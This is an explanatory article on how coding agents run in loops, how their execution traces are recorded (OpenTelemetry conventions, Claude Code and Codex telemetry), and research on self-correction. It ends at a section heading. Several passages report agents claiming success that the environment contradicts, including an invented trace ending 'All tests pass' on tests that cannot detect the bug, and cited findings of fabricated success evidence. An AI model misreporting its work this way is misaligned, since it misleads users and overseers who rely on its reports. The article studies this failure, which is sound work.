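# Execution traces and self-correction in coding agents

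## What a coding agent is and what its trace contains

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, using tools to read files, run commands and edit code. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are examples. Unlike a chatbot that returns code for a person to try, a coding agent tries the code itself, and one request can set off dozens of actions before it reports back. The software around the model can record all of these actions. The ordered record of one run is called a trace, or a "trajectory" in many papers. It contains model calls, tool calls, results, times and the number of tokens, which are the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Since 2023, researchers and developers have used traces to correct an agent during a task, to find the step where it went wrong, and to rewrite the instructions and software it runs on. When the agent does the correcting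 itself, this is usually called self-correction.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it's a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the turn.

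In this scheme, when the loop ends does not depend on the state of the code. A message such as "I have fixed the bug" stops the loop whether or not the bug is gone.

The prompt grows with every pass because it includes all the earlier calls and their results. A long task can fill the model's context window, which is the limit on the tokens it can handle in one call. Once the conversation passes a threshold, Codex therefore compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. The model then works from the condensed version, though a trace stored elsewhere can still hold the original.

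### The harness

The harness is everything around the model that people can edit without retraining it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide the harness into four parts in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*.

Context and memory management determines what the model receives at each call. It includes compaction and context files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and in which a team describes how its project works. Loop control limits the number of turns, detects when an agent keeps repeating a failing command, and hands subtasks to other agents. The tools turn the model's text into shell commands or file edits, usually inside a sandbox (a closed-off copy of a computer system), and trim the output that goes back to the model. Finally, when the model tries to finish, the harness can run the tests first and return any failures for repair. Shah and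 Kathrotia count stopping too early among the most common failures of coding agents and report that preventing agents from stopping before their work is verified brings some of the largest gains.

The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 in three harnesses on the same command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of the tasks in MiniSWE and 40% in Terminus 2.

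### A failed bug fix, step by step

Each model call or tool call in a trace is a span, a timed operation linked to the operation that started it. Products long recorded spans in their own formats, so Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) had to write a separate parser for each of the three agents they compared in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*. They reduced every record to thoughts, actions and results.

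The trace below is invented. The program is a calendar application, and the task is: "Exported CSV files show meeting times in UTC instead of the user's own time zone." The bug is in `export/csv_writer.py`, which writes the stored UTC time to the file without calling the function that converts it to the user's time zone.

| Step | What the agent does | Result | Prompt tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
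| 1 | Searches the code for "timezone" | Matches in `utils/timezones.py`, `settings.py` and `tests/test_timezones.py` | 6,200 | 4 |
| 2 | Opens `utils/timezones.py` | 60 lines, among them a function `to_local` | 6,400 | 3 |
| 3 | Concludes that `to_local` must be falling back to UTC; opens `settings.py` | Default zone: UTC | 7,300 | 5 |
| 4 | Edits `to_local` to use the account's zone in place of the default | File saved | 7,700 | 9 |
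| 5 | Runs `tests/test_timezones.py` | 12 tests pass | 8,100 | 7 |
| 6 | Runs a style checker on the edited file | No problems | 8,500 | 3 |
| 7 | Displays its changes | 1 file, 4 lines | 8,600 | 2 |
| 8 | Writes: "Exported files now show local times. All tests pass." | The loop stops | 8,900 | 4 |

The twelve tests pass, but they also passed before the edit, because none of them exports a file. The agent went wrong at step 3, when it settled on an explanation without checking that the export code uses `to_local` at all. The default it then found in `settings.py` seemed to support that explanation. Its search could hardly have found the faulty file, because the fault is that the file contains no time-zone code.

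The wrong file in this example is much less typical than the tests that could not have detected the bug. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that most runs find the right files, 72–81% even among failures. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied 643 runs of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol on 110 bug-fixing tasks. They captured each check the agent ran after its first edit and replayed it on the original, buggy code and on the developers' own fix. A test that passes on the buggy code cannot show that the bug is gone. Of the 2,548 passing checks that allowed this comparison, 46.0% gave no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted its work with no better positive evidence than such checks.

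The benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents extend the same software stage by stage, found a similar result. When an agent finished a stage with its own test passing, its work passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, a passing self-test made little difference. Of the attempts that ended with a passing self-test, 52.9% succeeded, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with a failing one.

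*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls the last line of the trace a "false success", meaning that the agent claims completion but the state of the environment contradicts it. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they are done. The invented agent reports a real test result, but Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of their failed runs.

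### Three uses of a trace

One use of a trace is to correct the current run. After step 5, the harness could rerun the twelve tests on the original code, where they also pass, and add that result to the prompt while the agent still has time to look elsewhere. Xu and Wu tested this approach with three groups of runs. In one, the agent was told whether its passing test also passed on the buggy code; in another, it received only a general reminder to reconsider its evidence; in the third, it received neither. Compared with the reminder, the specific feedback reduced the share of runs that ended on uninformative evidence by 7.8 percentage points, less than the 10 points Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The share of bugs repaired did not detectably change.

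It is also hard to detect a failing run in time. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the unrecoverable runs and seldom gave a warning while the run could still be saved.

Finding the cause after a run is easier in one respect, because the reader knows how the run ended. Someone who opens an exported file and still sees UTC can go back through the trace to step 3. The trace is necessary because the first symptom of a mistake can appear many steps after it. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the error that decided the outcome came at step 7 in the median case, and the first visible sign around step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into the project's folder. The command failed without printing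 anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. An error message appeared only at step 23. The invented trace is even harder to diagnose because it contains no symptom at all. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a product feature for this kind of reading, in which developers attach graders to stored traces to learn why an agent succeeds or fails.

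Developers can also use a trace to change the harness for later runs. After reading the calendar trace, a developer might add a check that prevents the agent from finishing a bug fix until it has produced a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The developer might also add the line "For time-zone bugs, look in `export/`" to the context file. The check would apply to almost any bug, while the line fits only this one and would take up room in every later prompt after the bug was fixed. Shah and Kathrotia describe the single run as an inner loop and the revision of the harness as an outer loop around it, in which a system diagnoses failures, proposes edits, validates them and deploys those that pass. They advise against drawing lessons from one failed run, which mixes chance errors with real defects in the harness. Failures that recur across many traces are a sounder basis for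 changes.

A correction succeeds if the bug is gone. A diagnosis is right if the step it names caused the failure, which is harder to establish. A change to the harness succeeds if it helps on other tasks, which can't be determined from the original trace.

### The agent's telemetry and the program's

Telemetry is data that software emits about its own execution. It consists of traces, logs (dated messages about single events) and metrics (running counts and measurements). In the example, both the agent and the calendar application can emit telemetry. The table above is the agent's telemetry. When a user exports a file, the calendar application can emit its own trace, with one span each for the request, the database query and writing the file.

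The agent's trace and the application's trace are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary, but they record different things. The agent's trace shows that the agent never opened `csv_writer.py`. If the application's developers had recorded the conversion of times as a span, the application's trace would reveal the fault itself by showing an export with no conversion. The agent can use the application's trace only if the harness includes a tool for reading it. The data it reads then appears in the agent's own trace as a tool result.

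### Verifiers and benchmarks

A verifier is the test suite, grading script, second model or person that checks whether the work is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a run from the state it leaves behind. For example, a booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the reservation is in the airline's database.

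In the calendar example, the agent chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the result. This is self-grading, in which the model that produced the work, or another copy of it, judges the work. An independent check uses a verifier that the agent cannot change and that does not rely on the agent's account of its work. For example, a person could export a file and read the times. A project's ordinary test suite falls between the two, because it runs mechanically but the agent can usually edit the test files and choose which to run. For this reason, the system in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where one agent rewrites another's harness, does not let the rewriting agent alter the verifier or the software that records the traces.

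Most experiments on traces and harnesses use a benchmark for their independent check, and two benchmarks recur. SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent must edit the project's code to resolve the report without seeing the tests. An edit succeeds only if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

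*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 hand-made tasks that an agent must complete from start to finish on the command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment and a test suite that checks the result.

The calendar agent would fail under SWE-bench's rule because its edit fixes nothing, even though it breaks nothing either. But the verdict is only as reliable as the tests, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

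Results are usually reported as pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. With N tasks and k runs of each, pass@1 is the number of successful runs divided by N × k. Repeated runs are needed because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

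A score can also rise because the harness has been fitted to the tasks that produce the score. The usual protection is to hold some tasks out of the improvement process and use them only to test its result. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 into 36 for development and 53 held out, with a similar mix of difficulty in both. Scores on sets this small are coarse, since with one run per task, each of the 53 held-out tasks accounts for almost two percentage points.

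Everyday coding tasks seldom come with a hidden test suite. The person who reports the calendar bug describes it in a sentence, and the agent has to find its own evidence that it located the fault and that its edit fixed it. The central question in the history of self-correction since 2023 is who or what decides that an agent has found and fixed an error.

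## Self-correction within a single run, 2023–2024

In March and April 2023, three groups published methods that let a language model revise its own work during a task, without retraining. Before trying again, a model using Self-Refine receives its own critique, one using Reflexion receives a note it has written about a failed attempt, and one using Self-Debugging receives an explanation of its code, usually with the results of running it. All three groups reported large gains, but by the autumn of 2024 other researchers had shown that much of the improvement depended on information the model could not have supplied itself, such as test results or the correct answers.

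### Critique, reflection and execution

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, and does not require running the code. The feedback prompt includes examples of good feedback, which names a specific fault and a way to fix it. The revision prompt contains the task, the answer and the feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat up to four times, stopping earlier if the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough. In one example, the model writes a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N, criticises the loop as slow and replaces it with the formula N(N+1)/2.

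With GPT-4, the share of dialogue replies that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs the model managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On school mathematics, however, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, so one of the founding papers already contained the kind of negative result that later studies reported. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's inability to detect its own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

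*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that works across repeated attempts at the same task. After an evaluator scores an attempt, the model reads the trace and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The reflection goes into a memory that holds at most three, and the next attempt starts from the beginning with the memory in its prompt. In a text simulation of a household, for example, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, went to look for a lamp elsewhere, and failed. Its reflection noted where the lamp was, and the second attempt succeeded. The lessons applied only to further attempts at that task; later systems kept them across tasks.

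The evaluator varied by experiment. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared the model's answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran them. With GPT-4, this raised pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions to be written from descriptions, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the model had written. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop ends when a program passes its tests, so the model doesn't correct a wrong program that passes.

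"Reflexion" reports results with parts of the method removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in a single attempt and 68% with both tests and reflection. With tests but no reflection it solved 60%, and with reflection but no tests only 52%. Without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and introduced errors. The sample is small (8 points is four problems), but the drop is what one would expect if the model can't judge its own code.

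Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe Self-Debugging, a method that includes running the code, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. The model writes a program, explains it in plain language, and then uses the explanation and any test results to decide whether to revise it. They compare this to rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a bug by explaining the code line by line to a toy duck. In one example, the model must list customers who have both an order "On Road" and an order "Shipped". Its first database query finds customers with either. Its explanation shows that this doesn't match the question, so it changes "or" to "and". The new query returns an empty table because no single order can have both statuses, so the model writes a third query, which works.

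Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the gain remains when the model can't run its code. When translating 560 C++ functions into Python, GPT-4 improved from 77.3% to 90.4% with test results and explanations, but to 78.4% at best without running the tests. On MBPP it improved from 72.8% to 80.6% with execution and to 76.4% without, so self-generated feedback helped in some cases. The translation result is weaker evidence because the model could see all ten tests that determined its score. On MBPP it saw one test of three, which is closer to real programming.

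### The arithmetic of a second look

A round of correction can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, the round changes accuracy by

(1 − p) × P(fix a wrong answer) − p × P(break a right one).

If 80% of a model's initial answers are right, and the model then fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones, accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04, a drop of 4 percentage points. Accuracy falls even though the model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, because it has four times as many right answers to break.

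A round of self-correction raises accuracy only if the ratio of the rate at which it fixes wrong answers to the rate at which it breaks correct ones exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy before the round. This threshold is 4 at an accuracy of 80% and 19 at 95%, so a model whose first answers are more accurate needs more reliable judgement to benefit from revising them.

If the harness requests a revision only when a test fails, correct answers that pass stay unchanged, so the chance of breaking them is close to zero. In the example above, a perfect test would turn the loss of 4 points into a gain of 4, even if the model were no better at repairs. An error message can also make a fix more likely, because it may identify the faulty line or show an input that produces the wrong output.

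Weak tests remove much of this advantage. The twelve tests in the calendar example passed despite the bug, so a harness that relied on them would never have triggered a revision. An incorrect test can also fail on correct code and lead the model to break it.

### Correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without such a signal. Xinyun Chen was also first author on the Self-Debugging paper. The researchers asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, they stopped the loop as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

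The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and GPT-4 answered 200 randomly chosen questions from each. The results, in percent correct, were as follows.

| Model and questions | First answer | Correct answer used to stop the loop | No outside feedback, round 1 | No outside feedback, round 2 |
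|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

If the loop stops once the model gives the known correct answer, the model never gets to change a right answer, so correction cannot lower the score. On multiple-choice questions, knowing that an answer was wrong also rules out one option. When the correct answers were not used to stop the loop, every score fell. GPT-4 got 13 fewer questions right out of 200 on GSM8K. GPT-3.5's score fell much more on CommonSenseQA, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option, since the wrong options often look relevant too.

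The size of the loss depended on the wording of the request. Of three versions tried on GPT-4-Turbo, one lowered its CommonSenseQA score from 84.0% to 74.5% in the first round, while another lowered its GSM8K score by only half a point, or one question. No version produced a gain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reviewing their answers did not help these models than that it must do serious harm.

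Huang and colleagues also questioned whether earlier comparisons were fair. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds reached 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine answers, and a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Some of the gains reported in Self-Refine came from an unclear first prompt. One task was to write sentences using a long list of given words, but the first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them. The feedback prompt then had the model identify missing words. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, and ChatGPT then covered 81.8% of the words in one attempt, compared with 67.0% after self-correction in the original study. When they applied the original correction prompts to these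 better first answers, coverage fell to 75.1%.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

For code, tests can provide the missing signal, but repair takes computation that could instead be used to write new programs from scratch. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on 300 programming problems from the APPS collection. In the repair condition, the model wrote several programs, and the system ran each against the problem's tests. If none passed, the model received the error from each failed program, explained what was wrong and wrote a repaired version. In the comparison condition, it wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. In both conditions, a problem counted as solved if any program passed the tests.

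The benefit of repair depended on how the attempts were divided between initial programs and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and made one repair of each, up to 20 programs in all, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. GPT-4's largest gain on these problems was 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only marginally and only with many initial programs. These comparisons do not count the tokens in the explanations generated for repair, though Olausson and colleagues report similar overall trends when they count tokens.

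Reliable tests make both repairing a failed program and starting over safe, because they can identify a correct program however it was produced. Repair is better only if the failed program and its explanation make the model more likely to succeed than starting over would. The failed program can also make success less likely if its basic approach is wrong, which may be why varied first attempts mattered more than many repairs.

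The quality of the explanation made a larger difference. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, with two explanations for each program. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when based on its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when based on the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. On manual reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. GPT-4 also never expressed doubt. The tests had already established that each program failed, so the difference comes from knowing why it was wrong.

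*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on self-correction up to May 2024. It found no major study in which a prompted model reliably improved on its best first answer in general tasks using only its own feedback. Studies that reported such gains had often used the correct answers during correction, as Reflexion did for its Wikipedia questions, or had started from poor prompts, as Self-Refine did. Tasks whose answers divide into parts that are easy to check were an exception. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name separately.

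Correction worked where tools provided reliable feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues give code generation as an example. It also worked after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, although many of these studies needed more than 100,000 examples. Their survey identifies feedback as the bottleneck, since models can generally revise an answer when they are reliably told what is wrong with it. Few studies had compared correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, so the survey leaves open whether correction is better.

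### Training a model to correct itself

Fine-tuning a model on successful corrections can fail to teach it to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The model got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% after being asked to correct itself. It fixed wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. In the formula's terms, it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and broke 30% of its right ones.

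They then collected cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one and trained it on those. Afterwards the model turned right answers into wrong ones even more often, on 19.6% of all problems. The training data contained only answers that needed changing, so they added examples in which a right answer stays the same. The model then broke fewer answers, but the net gain was only 0.4 points. When they made the same addition to another dataset, which paired wrong answers with right ones, the resulting model's second attempt neither fixed nor broke any answers.

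Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why fine-tuning a model on examples of self-correction often fails to teach it to correct itself. The examples contain the mistakes of the model that generated them, and the trained model makes different ones. Training can also easily produce a model that gives a good first answer and then does not revise it.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which scores the answers a model produces during training and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The model writes both attempts itself, so it practises on its own current mistakes. The first stage of training rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. This prevents the model from putting all its improvement into the first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. On MATH, the change in score between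 the first and second attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. On HumanEval, the improvement was 9.1 points.

SCoRe needs no outside feedback when someone uses the model, but its training depends on a program that checks answers. It is therefore easiest to apply to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code with good tests.

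Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, made reinforcement learning of this general kind more prominent. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and can notice and correct mistakes as they go. Comparing the answers before and after a request for review misses these corrections, because they have already improved the first answer. They also raise p, so a further review could spoil more correct answers. A model can therefore be much better at catching its own mistakes than GPT-4 was and still gain nothing from a request for review.

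### What remains of the negative result

The early methods are still in use. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Self-Refine among the ways to improve answers by using more computation when the model runs. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a version of Reflexion in which an evaluator scores the agent after each action and the memory still holds at most three reflections. Coding agents now routinely apply the central idea of Self-Debugging, since the harness adds the output of every command to the next prompt.

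SCoRe showed that language models can correct their reasoning without outside feedback if they are trained to do so. The 2023 figures are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and don't indicate how often a 2026 model would fix a wrong answer or break a right one. Asking a model to check its answer still gives it no new information about whether the answer is right. A gain in accuracy is still not evidence of self-correction if the correct answer was used to decide when to stop revising, or if fresh attempts using the same amount of compute would have produced better results.

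Recent coding agents can run programs, so experiments on them don't isolate self-correction without outside feedback. They do show that execution only partly solves the problem of self-correction when the agent chooses the tests. Reflexion was limited in 2023 because some wrong programs passed the tests it wrote. In 2026, on the much longer tasks of *FeatureArc*, passing a test the agent had written itself was still weak evidence of success. Better information about the tests may not be enough either, since it had no detectable effect on repairs in Xu and Wu's experiment.

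## How tool calls, tokens and traces came to be recorded, 2024–2026

The methods of 2023 needed a record of the run only until the task ended. Studying a failure a week later or comparing a thousand runs requires a stored trace that other programs can read. Early tools used different names for the same facts. OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* gives an example in which one engineer stores the model's name as `model`, another as `llm_model_name`, and a framework as `openai.request.model`. Putting all three in one chart requires translating them to a common name first.

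OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies already used to collect telemetry from ordinary software. It publishes standard names for telemetry data, which it calls semantic conventions. Greptime (2026), a database company, dates the project's working group on generative AI to April 2024. Early versions of the conventions recorded each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search, so the group later changed how the conventions store chat history.

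### A run as spans

The conventions describe an agent's run with three main kinds of span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the `invoke_agent` span, which covers the whole run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call, usually named `chat` followed by the model's name, and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. Every span includes its own ID, its parent's ID and its trace's ID, so a viewer can rebuild the tree of spans from separate records.

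The failed calendar fix from the first section had eight steps. The first seven each had a model call and a tool call, and the last had only a model call. Those 15 calls and the span that encloses them make 16 spans. The split of time between model and tools and the numbers of cached and output tokens are invented, like the rest of the example.

```
invoke_agent calendar-agent   37.0 s
├─ chat                        3.8 s   input 6,200   cached     0   output  60
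├─ execute_tool search         0.2 s
├─ chat                        2.9 s   input 6,400   cached 6,200   output  50
├─ execute_tool read_file      0.1 s
├─ chat                        4.9 s   input 7,300   cached 6,400   output 180
├─ execute_tool read_file      0.1 s
├─ chat                        8.9 s   input 7,700   cached 7,300   output 320
├─ execute_tool edit_file      0.1 s
├─ chat                        2.5 s   input 8,100   cached 7,700   output  60
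├─ execute_tool run_command    4.5 s
├─ chat                        2.0 s   input 8,500   cached 8,100   output  50
├─ execute_tool run_command    1.0 s
├─ chat                        1.9 s   input 8,600   cached 8,500   output  40
├─ execute_tool run_command    0.1 s
└─ chat                        4.0 s   input 8,900   cached 8,600   output  30
```

Each tool span has the same parent as the span for the model call that requested it, because the model call has already ended when the harness runs the tool. The parent links therefore show that both belong to the same run, but not which model call requested which tool. The tool-call identifier connects the two because it appears in both the model's output and the tool span. If the trace omits the model's output, a reader has to infer the connection from the timestamps.

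A span's details are called attributes. These are the main ones, with their values at step 3, where the agent settled on the wrong explanation and opened `settings.py`.

| Attribute | What it records | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model requested | The model's name |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | All tokens in the prompt, including cached ones | 7,300 |
| `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` | The part of the prompt that came from the provider's cache | 6,400 |
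| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens the model generated | 180 |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's output (only if someone turns it on) | The wrong explanation, if the model wrote it down, and the tool call |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool used | `read_file` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | What the agent passed to the tool (only if someone turns it on) | `settings.py` |
| `error.type` | Kind of error, if the operation ended in one | Absent |

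Version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, according to Greptime. These are the tokens a reasoning model generates while working towards an answer.

No span in the calendar run has an `error.type`, because every model call returned a response and every tool did what the agent asked. The attribute doesn't indicate whether an operation was the right one, so a search for failed spans would not find this run.

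OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a separate event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for recording a judgement of the work. It holds the name of the measure, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The label is needed because a score of 1 can be good on one scale and bad on another. The event should be attached to the span being evaluated or, if that span's identifier is not available, include the identifier of the model's response. Someone who exported a calendar file and still saw UTC could attach a "fail" to the `invoke_agent` span.

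The event has no attribute for who or what did the judging, so a hidden test suite, a person and the agent's own model can all produce the same label. A reader can't tell self-grading from an independent check unless the developer identifies the evaluator in the name of the measure or in the explanation.

### Common names that can still change

OpenTelemetry's own pages list its GenAI semantic conventions as "Development". Among the main attributes of a model-call span, only `error.type` and the server's address and port are stable, and these come from the general conventions for all software. The technology writer Vatsal Shah (2026), however, reported in the blog post *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* that the working group had stabilised the conventions in June 2026, and OpenObserve's blog describes core attributes as stable or as release candidates.

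OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short undated notice, directs readers there, and *Gen AI*, its register of attribute names, marks the attributes as moved. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and explains that it allows the conventions to change on their own schedule. The repository already existed in May. Wang also reports that on 21 August 2026 the repository still carried the "Development" label and had no official release.

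Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but Claude Code still exports the old one. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing tools should keep the version they already emit by default and offer newer names as an option. Two products can therefore both follow the conventions and use different names for the provider attribute. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, documents how to rename attributes before they reach its system and uses Claude Code as its example.

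### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code can send metrics, events and traces to a collector that the user or employer chooses. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation page, this export is off by default, and traces, which are in beta, also require a second setting.

The eight metrics are running totals, such as tokens, estimated cost, sessions, commits and lines changed. For the calendar run, they would show four changed lines and a few cents. Events are more detailed, with one for each user prompt, model request, tool result and permission decision, among others. Traces have roughly the same shape as the tree above, but their spans have different names: `claude_code.interaction` for the work on one prompt, `claude_code.llm_request` for a model call and `claude_code.tool` for a tool call. If the agent hands part of the task to a subagent, the subagent's spans appear beneath the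 tool call that started it.

In Claude Code's traces, each tool span has two child spans, one for the time spent waiting for permission and one for running the tool. A command that seems to have taken ten minutes may have spent nine of them waiting for a person to click "Yes". When a tool fails, Claude Code puts the error status on the child span for running the tool and leaves the tool span with no status. Honeycomb recommends passing a tool's error up to the parent span, so a query written for that arrangement would miss failures in Claude Code's traces.

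Events can be grouped by prompt without the tree. When a user submits a prompt, Claude Code creates a random identifier, `prompt.id`, and attaches it to every event until the next prompt. Filtering for the calendar request's identifier would return one prompt event, eight model requests and seven tool results, along with other events such as permission decisions. The built-in event counter restarts with each new process, so a resumed session can repeat numbers. Anthropic therefore advises sorting events by time and using the counter only to order those with the same time. Metrics don't include the identifier because a new value for every prompt would create an unlimited number of separate series.

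By default, Claude Code replaces most of the content with sizes and categories.

| Part of the run | Default export | Setting that adds the content |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Length | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` |
| Model's reply | Length | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` |
| Commands, file paths and other arguments | Tool name, size of the input | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
| Tool input and output in traces | Approximate size of the result | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` |
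| Complete model requests and responses | Nothing | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` |
| The model's extended thinking | Nothing | None |

The setting that records prompts also records replies unless the user switches replies off. The setting for complete requests reveals everything the other settings would, since each request contains the whole conversation so far. Claude Code cuts long content, by default at 60 KB, but it can write complete requests and responses to files instead.

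With the defaults, the calendar trace would show a search, two file reads and an edit, but no file names. A reader couldn't tell from it that the agent never opened `csv_writer.py`, which is the most important fact about the run.

Claude Code also keeps a fuller transcript of each session on the user's machine. Events carry identifiers that match entries in this file, so a developer can find the message behind an event. But Anthropic treats the transcript's format as internal and may change it with any release. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days unless the user sets a different period.

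### Codex and research logs

Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's late-2025 documentation, it can export OpenTelemetry events for model requests, approvals and tool results. Export is off by default, and prompt text is excluded unless the user chooses to include it. Event names begin with `codex.` instead of `claude_code.`, so a team that uses both products still has to map one set of names to the other.

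Research logs usually keep the content. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing models, writes a log of each evaluation with the input and expected answer for every task, the messages, the tool calls, the tokens used and the score. Benchmark tasks seldom contain private data, and other researchers need the messages to check how a model got its score. The score also makes these logs convenient for studying failures. Claude Code's telemetry can show that a command succeeded or that a user accepted an edit, but not whether the task was done. Much of the research on traces therefore uses benchmark runs, where the outcome is known and the content is complete, while companies deploying agents often have neither.

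### Counting tokens

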